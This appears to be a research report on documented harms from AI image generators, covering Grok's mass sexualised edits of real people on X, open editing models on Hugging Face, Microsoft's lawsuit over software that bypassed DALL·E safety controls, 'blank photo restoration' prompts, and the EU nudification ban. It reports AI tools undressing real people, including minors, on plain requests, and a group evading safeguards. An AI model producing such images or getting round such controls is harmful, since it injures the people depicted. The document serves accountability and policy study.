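In the largest documented case of harm from an image generator, around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X got Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. They did this mostly by asking, so the harm didn't depend on clever prompts or altered pictures. Incident records can show who was hurt, roughly how many people were affected, and whether anyone had to get past a safeguard, but they are much less useful for attacks that nobody noticed.

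### The Grok pictures

Grok has an account on X that edits pictures on request and posts the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days from 31 December 2025, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini.

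Users needed only a photograph and a few words to make harmful images with Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Guardian reported that some users coached one another on prompts, but apparently more to get the picture they wanted than to get past a filter, so an adversarial perturbation would hardly have helped them.

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Conger and colleagues did so for the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, did so from a random sample. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, made the third estimate for AI Forensics, another nonprofit, covering a slightly earlier period.

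| Who counted | Pictures examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised pictures of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 from about 29 December to 9 January | 65% were sexualised pictures of men, women or children, or 3 million in total |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women |

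Sampling error explains very little of the difference between 1.8 and 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's raw count as 12,995 out of 20,000, and in a random sample of that size the error on 65% is less than one percentage point. The definitions matter much more, because the CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43% of the pictures showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the newspaper's 41%.

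The CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few pictures, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it. Bouchaud found that 2% of pictures showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this figure includes 18-year-olds and pictures that weren't sexualised.

None of these totals is a count of abusive pictures. The CCDH didn't assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. But the summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. The Guardian reported better evidence about consent from a doctoral researcher at Trinity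 College Dublin. In a sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual pictures of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

The totals also count pictures rather than people. Conger and colleagues found that the women included influencers, musicians, actresses and people who appeared to be everyday users of X. They mention that a large deepfake forum once held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 videos per person. At the same ratio, 1.8 million pictures would show about 160,000 women. The true number could be very different, because making a deepfake video takes far more work than asking a chatbot for a picture.

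### How X and the regulators responded

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, X announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Conger and colleagues also found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

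Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and it was still collecting evidence. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK Information Commissioner's Office also opened an investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

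The European Commission was still investigating in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of the company's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Better image filters might have helped, but the company hadn't listed the image generator as a risk.

### Nine editing models and one plain request

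X could restrict Grok because it ran the service. Open models are harder to control because anyone can download them or build a tool around them. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, also hosts Spaces, free demos that let people use a model in their browser.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress that person, using no adversarial techniques. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the input picture.

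The test harmed nobody, because the person in the picture didn't exist. To learn what real users wanted, the researchers set up their own editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the input picture, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

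Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But the error messages could have pushed the figure up. Someone determined to get a nude may have reworded a failed request several times, while someone trying to remove a background may have gone elsewhere after one try. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't record accounts, so they couldn't count users. They also couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real. The figures are good evidence of demand, but not of how many people the Spaces on Hugging Face have harmed.

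*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviewed such tools before making them public. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026), the project's web page, describes a prototype from August that automatically finds Spaces capable of making these pictures, so a platform could look for them without waiting for complaints.

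### Microsoft's lawsuit

In a lawsuit it made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, which included the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft said the group built software to get round the service's safety controls and sold access to other people. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the generated pictures included sexual images of celebrities.

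This is closer to the attacks that researchers study, but the group also relied on ordinary theft. Stolen accounts make suspension, one of the operator's best defences, less effective, because it falls on the customer whose credentials were stolen and the abuser can switch to another account. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names private and didn't say how many people the pictures showed. It also didn't say in its announcements how many of the pictures the service would have refused without the special software, so the case is weak evidence about how much harm the evasion itself added.

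### Restoring a photograph that isn't there

In the spring of 2026, an X user named Kris Kashtanova posted that ChatGPT would produce strange pictures when asked to restore a photograph without one attached. Other users tried it and got frightening results. Gangwar (2026) repeated the experiment in June for the website Android Authority, in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*.

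ChatGPT invented disturbing scenes when given a blank white picture, but correctly replied that there was no attachment when nothing was attached. Google's Gemini did the opposite, returning the blank picture unchanged but inventing scenes when there was no attachment. Most of Gemini's scenes were harmless, though one seemed so close to illegal that the website didn't publish it.

Nobody had altered a picture, and the request wasn't openly for anything violent or sexual. But its wording primed the models for something unusual and pushed them to draw a picture when the right response was to request the missing file. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone made an ordinary request and forgot to attach a photograph.

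The British security company Mindgard got more serious results from the altered humorous prompts mentioned earlier. The pictures included sexual violence and crime scenes, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The researchers also warned that people could use the model to make sexual deepfakes of real people. OpenAI responded that it had investigated the "trend" and added safeguards against this type of prompt. It gave no failure rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how well the safeguards work.

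### Accidental exposure and deliberate misuse

Accidental exposure and deliberate misuse are easy to confuse because the pictures can look alike. Accidental exposure harms a user who didn't want the disturbing picture, while deliberate misuse usually harms someone other than the user who wanted it. The Grok requests and the pictures in Microsoft's lawsuit were mostly or entirely deliberate misuse.

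The restoration pictures are harder to classify. People who copied the request from X wanted to see something odd, but they may not have wanted the pictures they got. Neither Gangwar nor The News International identifies anyone who came across such a picture during ordinary work, so these reports show that accidental exposure is possible, but not that it has happened.

The distinction also affects which remedies work. A check on the finished picture helps in both cases. Suspending accounts can stop a persistent abuser but does nothing for a user who sees one horrible picture by accident. That user would benefit more from a model that detected the missing attachment.

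### Four measures of harm

Four measures help in comparing cases as different as these: how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and what the person responsible could have done without the attack. The first three describe the damage. The fourth shows how much of it the attack caused:

added harm = harm with the attack − harm the same people would have done without it

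Suppose 100 people each use an attack on a hosted service to make sexual pictures of a different person they know. If 80 of them would otherwise have made equally convincing pictures with an open model, blocking the attack would protect only 20 of the 100 victims.

The table applies the four measures to the Grok and restoration cases.

| Measure | Grok | Restoration requests |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Often high, because the pictures sexualised real people, some of them children | Usually low, but higher for extreme pictures or vulnerable viewers |
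| People affected | Unknown, probably many thousands | Unknown |
| Reversibility | Poor, because the pictures were public and easy to copy | The user can delete the picture, but may remember it |
| What people could do without an attack | The same thing, because plain requests worked | Find or make disturbing pictures in many other ways |

Images in the Grok case ranged in severity from pictures of consenting adults in swimwear, which may harm nobody, to sexual pictures of children, which are among the worst things a generator can produce. The harm can go well beyond embarrassment. Euronews (2026) cites a study that found higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts among people threatened with the release of sexual images.

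Removing the pictures was slow and incomplete. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Some that X had removed from posts were still available through a direct link. Even removing them all from X wouldn't have deleted the copies people had saved. When only one person sees a disturbing restoration picture and then deletes it, no copies are left to remove.

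For the fourth measure, the attack and the tool are separate questions. Grok's users didn't need an attack, and they also had other tools. The test on Hugging Face later confirmed that open models could do similar edits. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved thousands of models to Hugging Face after another site banned them. YouTube and X also directed more than 5.7 million users to specialised apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to research summarised in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026).

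The figures suggest that Grok added more than a little harm, even though many alternatives existed. Its output rose about fourteenfold within days and fell when X started to require payment, so many people probably used it because it was free and easy. Grok also posted its edits publicly, which a private app or a model on someone's own computer doesn't do by itself. Alternatives therefore reduce the harm a tool adds only if people would use them instead.

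The same evidence is a reason to doubt that many people will use adversarial attacks to make abusive pictures. If a small payment puts off many people who want such pictures, having to create a complicated perturbation should put off even more. The main exceptions are attackers with a strong reason to target one person and groups like the one in Microsoft's lawsuit, which do the difficult part once and sell the result.

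### How the EU ban defines the harm

The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The ban's definition covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second provision covers child sexual abuse material.

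A company may not offer a system in the EU that is intended to make such material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical changes to the system, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

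So the definition doesn't depend on whether someone got the picture with a plain request, a gibberish prompt or altered pixels. A fake nude is also equally humiliating for the victim whichever method someone used. The method does matter when regulators decide whether the provider's safeguards were good enough.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, argued in April that providers with proper safeguards shouldn't be liable when other people get around them. The final EU law only partly adopts this position. Under its preamble, safeguards should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable circumvention. Providers must also respond to circumvention that they observe or others report. Once researchers have published an attack, a provider will find it hard to argue that it was unforeseeable.

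The law doesn't set a success rate above which an outcome counts as reproducible. If 3% of adversarial prompts for such pictures worked, a provider could call each success a fluke, while a regulator could point out that an attacker can keep trying. The regulator's view seems closer to how attackers work, but the question will remain open until the first cases are decided.

The ban also covers fewer pictures than the Grok counts do. It excludes pictures of partly dressed people with no intimate parts showing, which would leave out many of the bikini pictures in the CCDH's 3 million, though other laws may still apply to them. The ban on use also excludes accidental generation, so a shopper whose virtual try-on produced a nude because someone had altered the garment picture wouldn't have broken it. The provider might still have to explain why its output check failed.

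The effect will depend on enforcement. On the first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they kept such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best answer when the Commission hasn't finished its Grok case under the old ones.

### What the records leave out

Researchers could count the Grok pictures that the account posted because they were public, but nobody outside the company could count those that people made privately in the app. Even public material can be hard to study. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the wider problem.

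News coverage introduces another bias. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that deepfake scandals tend to become public when they involve celebrities, but recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of the requests they recorded. Incident databases can inherit this bias. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), for example, bases its classification on a news article. An incident may also go unrecorded if the victim never learns of the picture or is too ashamed to report it.

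Subtle manipulation is even less likely to appear in these records. Users won't complain about a slant they don't notice, and a complaint about a visible fault will probably be recorded as an ordinary failure. None of the cases above involved a hidden perturbation that harmed an unsuspecting user, but how strong this evidence is depends on how often such an attack would be reported.

Suppose an attack has affected 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a public report that correctly identifies the cause. There is then a 90% chance of no reports. If each person's chance is 1 in 100, the chance of no reports falls below 1 in 20,000. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that altered reference pictures haven't been giving large numbers of people unexpected nudes, since some victims would probably have complained and somebody could have examined the file.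 It is very weak evidence against widespread harm from slanted prompts and faint logos, which could have affected far more than 1,000 people without anyone reporting them.
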